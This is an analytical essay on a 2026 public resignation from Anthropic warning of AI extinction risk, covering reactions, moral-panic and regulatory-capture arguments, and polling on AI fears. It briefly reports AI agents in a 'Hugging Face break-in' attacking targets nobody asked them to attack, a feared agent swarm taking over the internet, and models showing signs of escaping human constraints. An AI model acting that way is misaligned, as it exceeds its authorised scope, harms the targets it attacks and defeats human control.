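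On 8 September Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text. In seven posts he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound calm in the press admit their fear in private. He thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

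Senior colleagues backed him within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger considers current risks low but worries about superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself. Paul Christiano wrote that a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control could come in the very near term and that most people could die, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

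By 13 September the first post had 169 million views. Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn about six million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about one million. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, thinks this post drew more views because people still working at the companies confirmed its account.

Coxon appeared on Fox News with Bret Baier and on CNN with Anderson Cooper. He told Baier that self-improving AI could become capable of taking over the world by the end of the decade, and he called for international cooperation. Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon, like others before him, left people anxious without telling them what to do. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, cites a count of 22 governors and members of Congress who responded with calls for regulation. They were 19 Democrats and three Republicans, including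 Senator Ted Cruz, who called the risk "scary as hell".

On 10 September, however, President Trump dismissed the fear of extinction, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop". David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that Anthropic's planned public share offering must wait for an investigation of the whistleblower's claims.

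On 12 September Dario Amodei made his own call for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had made progress drastically faster since about that summer, and that agents in the Hugging Face break-in had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, but that an extra year or two now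 could greatly reduce the risk.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. The next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". As paddo points out, the two agree about the danger but not the remedy, because Amodei's plan lets training continue.

Responding from his golf resort in Ireland, Trump conceded that guardrails were possible, but said "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Later that month, a memo attacking Amodei and effective altruism began to circulate in the White House.

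The administration's policy was less hostile than its language. In a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) applauds the administration for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He also notes that a White House accord on superintelligence recommended steps like his own. He proposes a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He still rejects a pause, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. The company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds it frustrating that Amodei opens with AI's great promise and asserts without argument that things will go well if everyone does their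 job.

### What insiders can testify to

The people who took the warnings seriously treated them as first-hand accounts. Axios had talked to dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them increasingly frightened. Its journalists thought it reckless to ignore people who can see unreleased models, though they conceded that the warnings were too vague for outsiders to check.

Insiders know how fast their models are improving, how often the models misbehave, and what their bosses say in private. But they have never seen a superintelligence, so they rely on the same arguments as everyone else about whether one would kill people. Hubinger's 10% belongs with the other P(doom) estimates and matters mainly because of who gave it.

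Reports of Coxon's time at Anthropic range from six weeks to five months, and he worked on pretraining, not alignment, so his claim about what his colleagues believe would have been weak evidence without their replies.

Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, added that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Even if he is right, greater knowledge may not be the cause. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it took the danger too lightly, and its early recruits often joined for the same reason. So the longest-serving employees would be the most worried even if they had learned nothing since. In Grace's 2023 survey, which covered the whole field, the most cited researchers were no more worried than the rest.

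### What it would take to call it a moral panic

Others saw the events of September as an outbreak of fear. Sociologists call public alarm a moral panic when it is out of proportion to the evidence for a threat. The standard example comes from Stanley Cohen's *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972). At Easter 1964, groups of bored teenagers known as mods and rockers scuffled in the English seaside town of Clacton and did about £500 of damage. Newspapers described a day of terror, the police and courts cracked down, and politicians called for new powers. Cohen accepted that there had been trouble in Clacton but argued that the reaction bore little relation to it.

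Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda later proposed five criteria, which fit September unevenly.

| Criterion | Meaning | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Many people become more worried | Attention rose enormously, but views of a thread don't measure worry |
| Hostility | People blame a group and treat it as an enemy | Worriers blamed AI companies, and Trump's allies blamed effective altruists |
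| Consensus | A large part of society agrees that the threat is serious | Some politicians in both parties said so, and the president denied it |
| Disproportion | The alarm far exceeds the danger | This is the question in dispute |
| Volatility | The alarm flares up and soon fades | It flared up within hours, but company leaders were still proposing laws in late November |

Calling the fear of AI a moral panic implies that the fear is out of proportion to the risk. In 1986 the sociologist P. A. J. Waddington objected that his colleagues often called a reaction disproportionate without saying what a proportionate one would be. They could at least have counted broken windows or muggings. Nobody can count extinctions, so a critic who calls the fear of AI a moral panic needs a separate argument that the risk is small.

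Goode and Ben-Yehuda also suggest signs of disproportion that can be checked without knowing the true size of the danger. One is that people invent or inflate figures. This sign is mostly missing, since Hubinger gave his figure as a personal opinion and it was close to what Hinton and many surveyed researchers had said. Another is that attention jumps while the danger stays the same. This fits better, since Coxon's thread made much the same argument as Leike's and had 28 times the views. But since 2024, AI had started to speed up AI research, and a group of agents had attacked a company unprompted. Those changes could justify more concern, though hardly 28 times as much.

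Whether the fear is proportionate also depends on what people do about it. It would take a far smaller risk to justify the July letter's request for tools than to justify the ban on superintelligence that some members of Congress want.

The criteria for a moral panic also apply to the reaction against worriers. The White House memo presents a small movement as a threat to ordinary Americans and links it to abortion, veganism and rights for machines. This portrayal makes the movement a folk devil in Cohen's sense. Anyone who calls either alarm a panic should test the other by the same criteria.

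### Why this warning spread

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, offers two explanations that don't depend on whether Coxon's claims are true. By September, Americans were already angry about data centres. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of the year. When Hinton left Google in 2023, hardly anyone outside the industry had a grievance that would have made them receptive to his warning.

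The other explanation is an availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. Economists have a simple model of a related process, the information cascade. Suppose people decide one after another whether a danger is real. Each has some private evidence that points the right way 60% of the time, and each can see what earlier people decided. If the first two agree, the third does best to copy them whatever their own evidence suggests, and so does everybody after that. The chance that the crowd settles on the wrong answer is:

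0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.16 / 0.52 = 31%

In a cascade, a million people may know no more than the first two did, whereas if they had pooled their evidence they would almost never be wrong. As Lichtenberg stresses, a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the reaction is not evidence for or against the warning.

Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, in which people already hold a belief but hide it until others admit to it first. The term fits the company employees better than the public, if Coxon is right about what executives say in private. It doesn't fit Hubinger very well, because he had been publishing papers on how AI might deceive its makers since 2019.

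Research on news coverage partly supports the idea that the press amplifies such moments. Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund analysed 5,846 English-language news articles from the six months before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Coverage of AI rose tenfold after the launch, relied more on experts and political leaders, and linked AI more closely with danger. In 2018, however, J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined 760 articles in British news outlets and found that nearly 60% were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. About a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The two studies are compatible, since the press may have followed the industry's optimism in 2018 and its fears after 2022. Neither study compared the coverage with the actual level of risk, so neither can establish that the coverage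 was a moral panic.

Some of the September coverage left out information readers needed. The Wall Street Journal broke the story and, according to The Daily Wire, didn't mention until the tenth paragraph that Coxon was new to the company.

### Was the resignation staged?

The Daily Wire called the episode "an op". The Journal's exclusive appeared about 18 minutes before Coxon's thread. Within 15 minutes, staff at three groups that campaign for AI regulation had reposted the thread. Two of the groups, and an affiliate of the third, had received grants from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. According to the organisations' websites, the grants included more than $2.5 million for the AI Futures Project. Baier asked Coxon whether he had coordinated with a third party, and Coxon said he hadn't.

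The timing shows that Coxon talked to a newspaper before he posted, as people who resign in public often do. The grants show that Tallinn gives money to people who worry about AI. He has said for many years that he worries about it too, so one would expect such grants if he is sincere. No evidence has emerged that Anthropic sent Coxon. He accused the company of acting irresponsibly and raised the possibility of a ban that it opposes, which someone acting on its behalf would be unlikely to do.

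The financial evidence also makes a stunt less likely. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested and had nothing to gain from the company's valuation. It is unclear whether he still holds shares in OpenAI.

### Effective altruism and the charge of being a cult

The White House memo makes the most elaborate case that the worriers are a sect. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, report that a political adviser to Trump from outside the White House wrote it. The adviser claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "shrimp over families". The memo names Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the network. Both deny being effective altruists. Dislike of effective altruism extends beyond Trump's supporters. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo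 that the movement's beliefs are crazy and dangerous.

The ties are real, and some of them are on public record. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, used to run Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of work on AI risk. When it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela and shared a house with Dario Amodei and Christiano. It also disclosed that both men, who then worked at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous donor until his conviction for fraud, put about $500 million of his companies' money into the next round.

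A few dozen people who knew one another socially shaped much of the field. This gives outsiders good reason to look for shared blind spots, but it doesn't show that the arguments are wrong, since friends and relatives also founded a good deal of modern physics.

The best academic study of the question, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes a community held together by web forums and career advice, forecasting, its own research papers, and prize competitions. In their account, these reinforce one another. A student reads a forum, gets advice to work on AI safety, wins a grant from a donor who reads the same forum, and publishes work that the next student will read there. Ahmed and colleagues argue that moral conviction and claims to knowledge become hard to separate in such a setting, and that people should understand this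 before relying on the claims.

Selection makes the problem worse. Suppose 1,000 students hear the case for extinction risk and 50 find it convincing. If those 50 take the safety jobs, a survey of safety researchers will show that nearly all are worried, although 95% of the students were unconvinced. A safety researcher who becomes a sceptic may also have to find a new career. The movement isn't a cross-section of society either. In its own 2022 survey, about two-thirds of respondents were men and about three-quarters were white.

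"Cult" is still a poor description, because cults punish dissent and this community has sometimes rewarded it. In 2023 Open Philanthropy split $225,000 between the six winners of a contest for essays that might change its mind about AI. One of the two first prizes went to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish for arguing that interest rates show no sign of transformative AI. The other went to an essay by Quintin Pope, who rejects the comparison with evolution that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on. The prizes show a willingness to listen, but not that anyone changed their mind. The community's leading figures also disagree in public about whether P(doom) is nearer 10% or 99%.

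The opposing camp is subject to selection effects too. eNCA describes the accelerationists as a group led by venture capitalists, close to the investor Peter Thiel and influential in the White House. Someone who thought AI might kill everyone would be less likely to become a partner in a fund that invests in it. The camps also don't match the political parties. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has helped fund a campaign group that fights regulation.

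### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is when an industry gets rules written for its own benefit. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971. It works because many costs of obeying a rule are fixed. Audits that cost $20 million a year would hardly affect a company with revenue of $50 billion, but would probably force one with revenue of $50 million to close.

Sacks applied this to AI in October 2025, after Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote an essay comparing AI to "a real and mysterious creature" that people must learn to tame (quoted by 404 Media). Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed the company for a frenzy of state laws that he said hurt start-ups, according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. Vice President JD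 Vance had voiced a similar suspicion in Paris in February 2025. But Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that by spring 2026 a new model had led officials to reconsider.

Anthropic's lobbying for regulation is well documented, but there is much less evidence that it wants rules designed to crush small rivals. The California law it endorsed in 2025 puts its heaviest duties only on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Amodei's September plan is more open to suspicion, because in it he asks the government to let competitors agree on limits to their progress. A cartel would want that permission, but so would companies honestly trying to escape a dangerous race, so it matters who sets and checks the limits.

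In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race, is about to sell shares, and talks of a potential market of $30 trillion. He therefore doesn't think Amodei should be the one to set the pace.

Karpf thinks a slowdown would suit Anthropic because the company is ahead, while The Daily Wire thinks Anthropic wants regulation because OpenAI has overtaken it. If a company can be said to have a motive for the same behaviour whether it is ahead or behind, that motive explains very little.

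### Hype, and the money on the other side

Critics who call the warnings hype say a company makes its product sound powerful by calling it dangerous. Investors may well hear "this could end the world" as "this could be worth trillions", and Marcus thinks they have. But this is a strange way to advertise, and the Daily Wire, though it suspects a stunt, compares it to a restaurant boasting about what its new burrito will do to your intestines. In September the warnings also gave Sacks a reason to demand a halt to the share sale. The writer Cal Newport treated Hubinger's words as a threat, rather than as testimony or marketing, under the headline *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

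Hype also doesn't explain warnings from people who have no AI product to sell. Hinton gave up his job at Google, and Yudkowsky and Soares want the whole industry to stop. Hype may still explain some of what companies choose to publicise. A company that emphasises distant superintelligence can look responsible while saying less about the faults of the product it sells now.

People who deny the risk have financial interests at least as large. Nvidia's sales depend on companies continuing to buy chips, so Jensen Huang would lose a great deal from a slowdown. Andreessen and Sacks made their careers as technology investors. When Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) pointed out that he and others on the White House AI team come from wealthy Silicon Valley circles themselves. LeCun's new company will do better if investors believe LLMs are a dead end. Both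 sides also spend on politics. A campaign group backed by Andreessen's firm and Brockman started in 2025 with more than $100 million, and Anthropic has given $20 million to a rival group.

Sceptics tend to mention the first set of interests and worriers the second. In October 2025 another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, wrote of an "AI safety industrial complex" (Fortune (2025)), but "industrial complex" could also describe the companies that sell chips and data centres.

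### What a motive can and can't show

Learning about a motive should change how much weight you give to someone's word. Suppose you put the chance of serious danger at 10%, and an insider who would warn people 80% of the time if the danger were serious, and 20% of the time if it weren't, gives a warning. Your estimate should rise to:

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31%

Now suppose you learn that the insider's employer profits from fear, and that the insider would have warned people 80% of the time whether or not the danger was real. The warning is then not evidence for or against the danger, so your estimate goes back to 10%, but no lower. Similarly, if Huang would call the risk nonsense whatever the facts were, his saying so is no reason to change your estimate.

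Discrediting everyone's motives would therefore not affect the arguments about goals, correction and power. The people with the least at stake also disagree with each other. Pinker and Mitchell have no AI company to protect and think the fear is overblown. Most of the academics in Grace's survey don't work for an AI company either, and their median estimate was 5%, the same as for researchers in industry.

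Motives matter more in policy. A government needs the companies' knowledge, but it doesn't have to trust their claims. It can pay for its own tests and let people who own no shares in the companies decide what counts as safe. Amodei's evaluators are a step in that direction, as long as Anthropic doesn't choose them.

### A warning from the Chinese Communist Party's journal

China first responded to the American proposals with scorn, calling pacing the frontier a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Its suspicion was understandable, because Amodei's plan would slow AI down while preserving America's lead, and he wants to keep the export controls that deny China the best chips.

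In November, however, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

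The American president dismissed the danger while company leaders and senators warned of it. In China, the warning appeared in the ruling party's journal, *Qiushi*, and no Chinese equivalent of Sacks answered it there. Because *Qiushi* prints what the party is willing to endorse, the lack of a reply doesn't mean Chinese experts agree with one another. The warning also doesn't show that China will slow down.

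The essay is hard to attribute to effective altruism or Anthropic's share sale, though an American sceptic could find another motive, since China has fewer advanced chips and would gain if those ahead of it waited. The essay also weakens one argument against talks, that only Americans take the danger seriously enough to discuss it.

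## What the public believes

Within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation, pollsters were asking Americans whether AI might destroy humanity, and most said it might. But the answers depend heavily on the question, and people who say they are concerned about extinction may mean anything from near-certainty that it will happen to a passing worry.

### The polls of September 2026

Public First, a London firm, polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. Another 22% thought the risk was very small or didn't exist, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026).

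Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reported a higher figure for a milder question, which was how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". It found that 73% were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%), while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

Quinnipiac also asked which danger worried people more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. So the public's main fear isn't the loss of control that Yudkowsky and Hinton write about. However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reported that most Americans do worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The two results are compatible, because someone who worries about both dangers could choose only one in Quinnipiac's question.

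Few people trust those who run the AI companies. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in them, including 45% who had none. But people can distrust these leaders and still believe them when they say their own product is dangerous. In Politico's poll, about half thought AI leaders who warn of extinction really believe what they say, and only 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

### What "concerned" measures

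Concern depends on both how likely people think something is and how bad they think it would be. A parent of small children who sees a 2% chance of extinction might be very concerned, while someone who sees a 30% chance, but only after several centuries, might not be concerned at all. Quinnipiac's 73% therefore can't be converted into a P(doom). Politico's 63% can't be either, because nobody told respondents whether a "moderate" risk meant 5% or 50%.

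Polls that ask how likely extinction is come closer to measuring a probability, but the answers still vary with the wording. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

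The second figure is about half the first, although AI had become much more capable in the eight months between the polls. Registered voters aren't quite the same group as all adults, and the two pollsters may have offered different answer choices. "Destroy" is also a looser word than "extinct". Someone who says AI will destroy humanity could mean that it will ruin people's minds or take away their purpose.

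Poll results on policy depend just as much on which answers people can choose from. In three polls of Americans, support for halting AI development ranged from under a third to almost two-thirds. The highest figure comes from a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the campaign group behind the call for a ban on superintelligence.

| Poll | What respondents could choose | Support for a halt |
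|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Whether to support an immediate pause until AI is proven safe | Just under two-thirds |
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | Pause because AI is already "good enough", or continue because of the benefits | 48% (31% chose to continue) |
| Quinnipiac, 30 September 2026 | Four options, including stopping until safety can be evaluated and slowing down | 30% (47% chose to slow down) |

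Many people who would otherwise accept a pause seem to prefer slowing down when a poll offers that option. CBS News likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. A campaigner for a ban could cite the poll in the first row of the table, and an opponent could cite the one in the third. The safest conclusion is that a large majority wants AI companies to go more slowly. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% chose either stopping or slowing down, and 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that delayed development.

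The Forecasting Research Institute's experiment with college graduates showed that asking for numbers doesn't necessarily give steadier results. Some online respondents also answer carelessly. Pew once found that 12% of people under 30 in one type of online poll claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Some of the 17% who called the destruction of humanity almost certain may have been just as careless.

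### What people mention by themselves

Polls about extinction also suggest the idea to people who may not have been thinking about it. When YouGov asked Americans about many possible effects of technology in March 2026, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, compared with 84% who were concerned about its effects on misinformation and 83% about privacy. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had just read.

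YouGov has also used an AI interviewer to ask open-ended questions, so that people could raise their own subjects. Almost a third of the Americans interviewed talked about corporate responsibility, such as whether developers put profit first. In Britain, 32% of interviewees brought up fraud, deepfakes and other misuse.

People often mention jobs too. In June, 71% of Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, gave the Associated Press a typical mixture of worries. His first was that self-driving trucks would take his job, but he also mentioned *The Terminator*, a film about robots that try to wipe out humanity. He didn't know where AI would end up, and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence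 is developing too fast*).

### Change since 2021

General unease about AI rose once, soon after the release of ChatGPT, and has barely changed since. Pew has asked for years whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited, more concerned, or equally both.

| Date of survey | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% |
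| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |
| June 2026 | 52% |

Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults.

Polls show little sign that the September warnings changed these broader opinions. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Six months later, after the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's thread, the figure was 53%. In May, well before company leaders called for a slower pace, 71% told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too fast. The polling centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults a similar question between 24 and 28 September, and 64% said AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026).

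Fear of extinction may have changed differently. In November 2023, YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) found that 43% of 1,989 adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Since then, concern has risen a great deal, but only on one side of politics.

It is too early to tell whether the fear has lasted beyond September. YouGov's *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026), from 5 November, is about AI's effects on society as a whole, so it can't settle this.

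### Why liberals became more worried than conservatives

The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. That is far more than chance would explain. Among conservatives, the share went from 45% to 44%, a change well within the margin of error.

The size of the split depends on the question. It was largest in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reports on a poll for The Economist.

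| Date | Opinion | Democrats, liberals or Harris voters | Republicans, conservatives or Trump voters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% | 45% | −3 |
| March 2026 | Concerned about "a technology" ending the human race | 46% | 37% | +9 |
| 29 May–1 June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | +5 |
| September 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% | 44% | +17 |
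| 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 70% | 60% | +10 |
| 18–21 September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | +24 |
| 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | +22 |

One explanation is that people are adopting the president's view. Trump has promoted AI since he returned to office in January 2025, and he dismissed the fear of extinction two days after Coxon resigned. The gap between the parties on the two questions about speed grew from 5 points in early June to 22 in late September, which fits this explanation. But different pollsters asked those questions, so part of the change may come from their methods. Trump's September remarks can't have started the split, because YouGov had already found a 9-point gap between the parties in March.

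A related explanation is that people feel gloomier about almost everything when the other party is in power. This would account for some of the split, since in March YouGov asked about "a technology" without naming it. It would also explain why conservatives were, if anything, slightly more worried in 2023, when Joe Biden was president. But conservatives should then have become calmer after Trump's return, and they didn't.

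Perhaps two changes cancelled out among conservatives. Suppose better AI and louder warnings raised everybody's concern by the same amount, c, and the change of president raised liberals' concern and lowered conservatives' concern by p. Then:

c + p = 19 and c − p = −1

This gives c = 9 and p = 10. On these assumptions, both sides became about nine points more worried for reasons unrelated to party, but politics offset the increase among conservatives. Nobody has shown that the two effects were this neat, but the calculation shows how a flat trend can result from two opposing changes.

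Who gives the warning also seems to matter. Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, told people that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. This is the most direct evidence for any of the explanations, because the firm tested the argument on people instead of comparing polls. However, the test doesn't show why conservatives were unconvinced. Most of the warnings in September came from people like these three.

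Distrust of AI companies is a weaker explanation. Liberals may well dislike the industry's closeness to Trump, but three-quarters of the country has little or no trust in AI leaders, and that must include many conservatives.

The partisan split is also smaller than the last rows of the table suggest. In Politico's poll, the 17% who thought disaster was almost certain were evenly divided between Harris and Trump voters. AP-NORC found that about eight in ten adults, and similar shares of both parties, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Republicans and Democrats differed more on competing with China and protecting the environment.

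### The public compared with experts

Pew published the best-known comparison of public and expert opinion in April 2025. It surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found among authors and speakers at AI conferences.

| | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
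| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| Worried that government won't regulate AI enough | 58% | 56% |

The experts were far more hopeful than the public about AI's effects in general, but just as likely to want stricter regulation. Their optimism doesn't show that they dismissed the risk of extinction. Most of the AI researchers in Grace's survey were optimistic too, but their median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction was 5%. A researcher who gave that estimate could easily have told Politico's pollster that the risk was moderate. So the typical researcher and the typical member of the public may disagree less about extinction than Pew's table suggests.

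Researchers and the public differ more at the extreme. Only about 5% of researchers gave extinction or permanent disempowerment a probability above 70%, while 17% of the public called the destruction of humanity almost certain. Even if a third of that 17% answered carelessly, near-certainty is still more common among the public.

The public fears AI but also has a low opinion of the technology. In late May, 43% told YouGov that AI's thinking and reasoning were worse than people's, and 21% said they were about the same. Todd found that the public has also underestimated recent progress. Most prominent worriers reason from how capable AI is becoming. Many ordinary people seem to be similarly worried without relying on that premise, perhaps because they are thinking of misuse or of what companies they distrust will do with AI.

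### Other countries

Americans are unusually uneasy about AI. In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about it. Half of Americans and half of Italians were more concerned than excited, compared with 34% of people in the typical country and 16% in South Korea. Pew used the same wording everywhere, which makes this a better comparison than most, though words such as "concerned" don't mean exactly the same thing in every language.

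Pew didn't include China in that survey. The polling company Ipsos found in 2024 that 83% of people there thought products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39% in the United States. Its Chinese respondents answered online and were more urban and better educated than the country's population as a whole, and people may be cautious about criticising a technology their government promotes. Someone could also like today's products and still fear a later superintelligence.

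Concern has been growing in Britain. When YouGov asked Britons to pick the three likeliest causes of human extinction, the share who included robots or AI rose from 7% in February 2022 to 17% in May 2023. These figures look low next to the American ones partly because respondents could pick only three causes, and the alternatives included nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in the week of the September warnings, indicates that the trend has continued.

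### Daily use and votes

Fear of AI hasn't stopped people from using it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of American adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. In the Yahoo News poll, where more than half of respondents thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, 85% of those who had used a chatbot found it at least somewhat helpful.

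Some critics take this as a sign that people don't mean what they tell pollsters, much as Cowen doubts worriers who don't buy put options. But giving up a chatbot would do almost nothing for a person's safety, and people who fear climate change still fly for similar reasons. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10%, a billion people use AI, and each contributes equally to the danger. A user who stopped would cut their own chance of being killed by AI by one in ten billion, about the risk of dying while driving a dozen metres on an American road.

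Voting is easier than giving up a useful tool, so it should be a better test of how much the fear matters to people. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters listed AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or 25% of all voters, left AI out of their top two. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they can see its effects in their own lives. Some may also believe that politicians can't do anything about it.

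Voters who wanted to act on the fear would have had trouble choosing a party in the November 2026 midterms. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI, but that hadn't given the Democrats a clear lead. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres became prominent in several major races. Opposition to them is a local grievance about electricity, water and land, and voters can share it without having thought about superintelligence.

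The Argument's poll was taken before the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, so AI may matter more to voters now. Jain compares the subject to abortion, where polls taken while the *Roe v. Wade* ruling still protected abortion rights gave little hint of how badly overturning it would hurt Republicans.

Politicians who want to regulate AI may not need to wait for such a shock. Engagious tested six policies, including a compulsory "kill switch" for use in a crisis and tighter export controls on AI chips, and found that people supported them whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Support for regulation is therefore poor evidence of how many people fear extinction.
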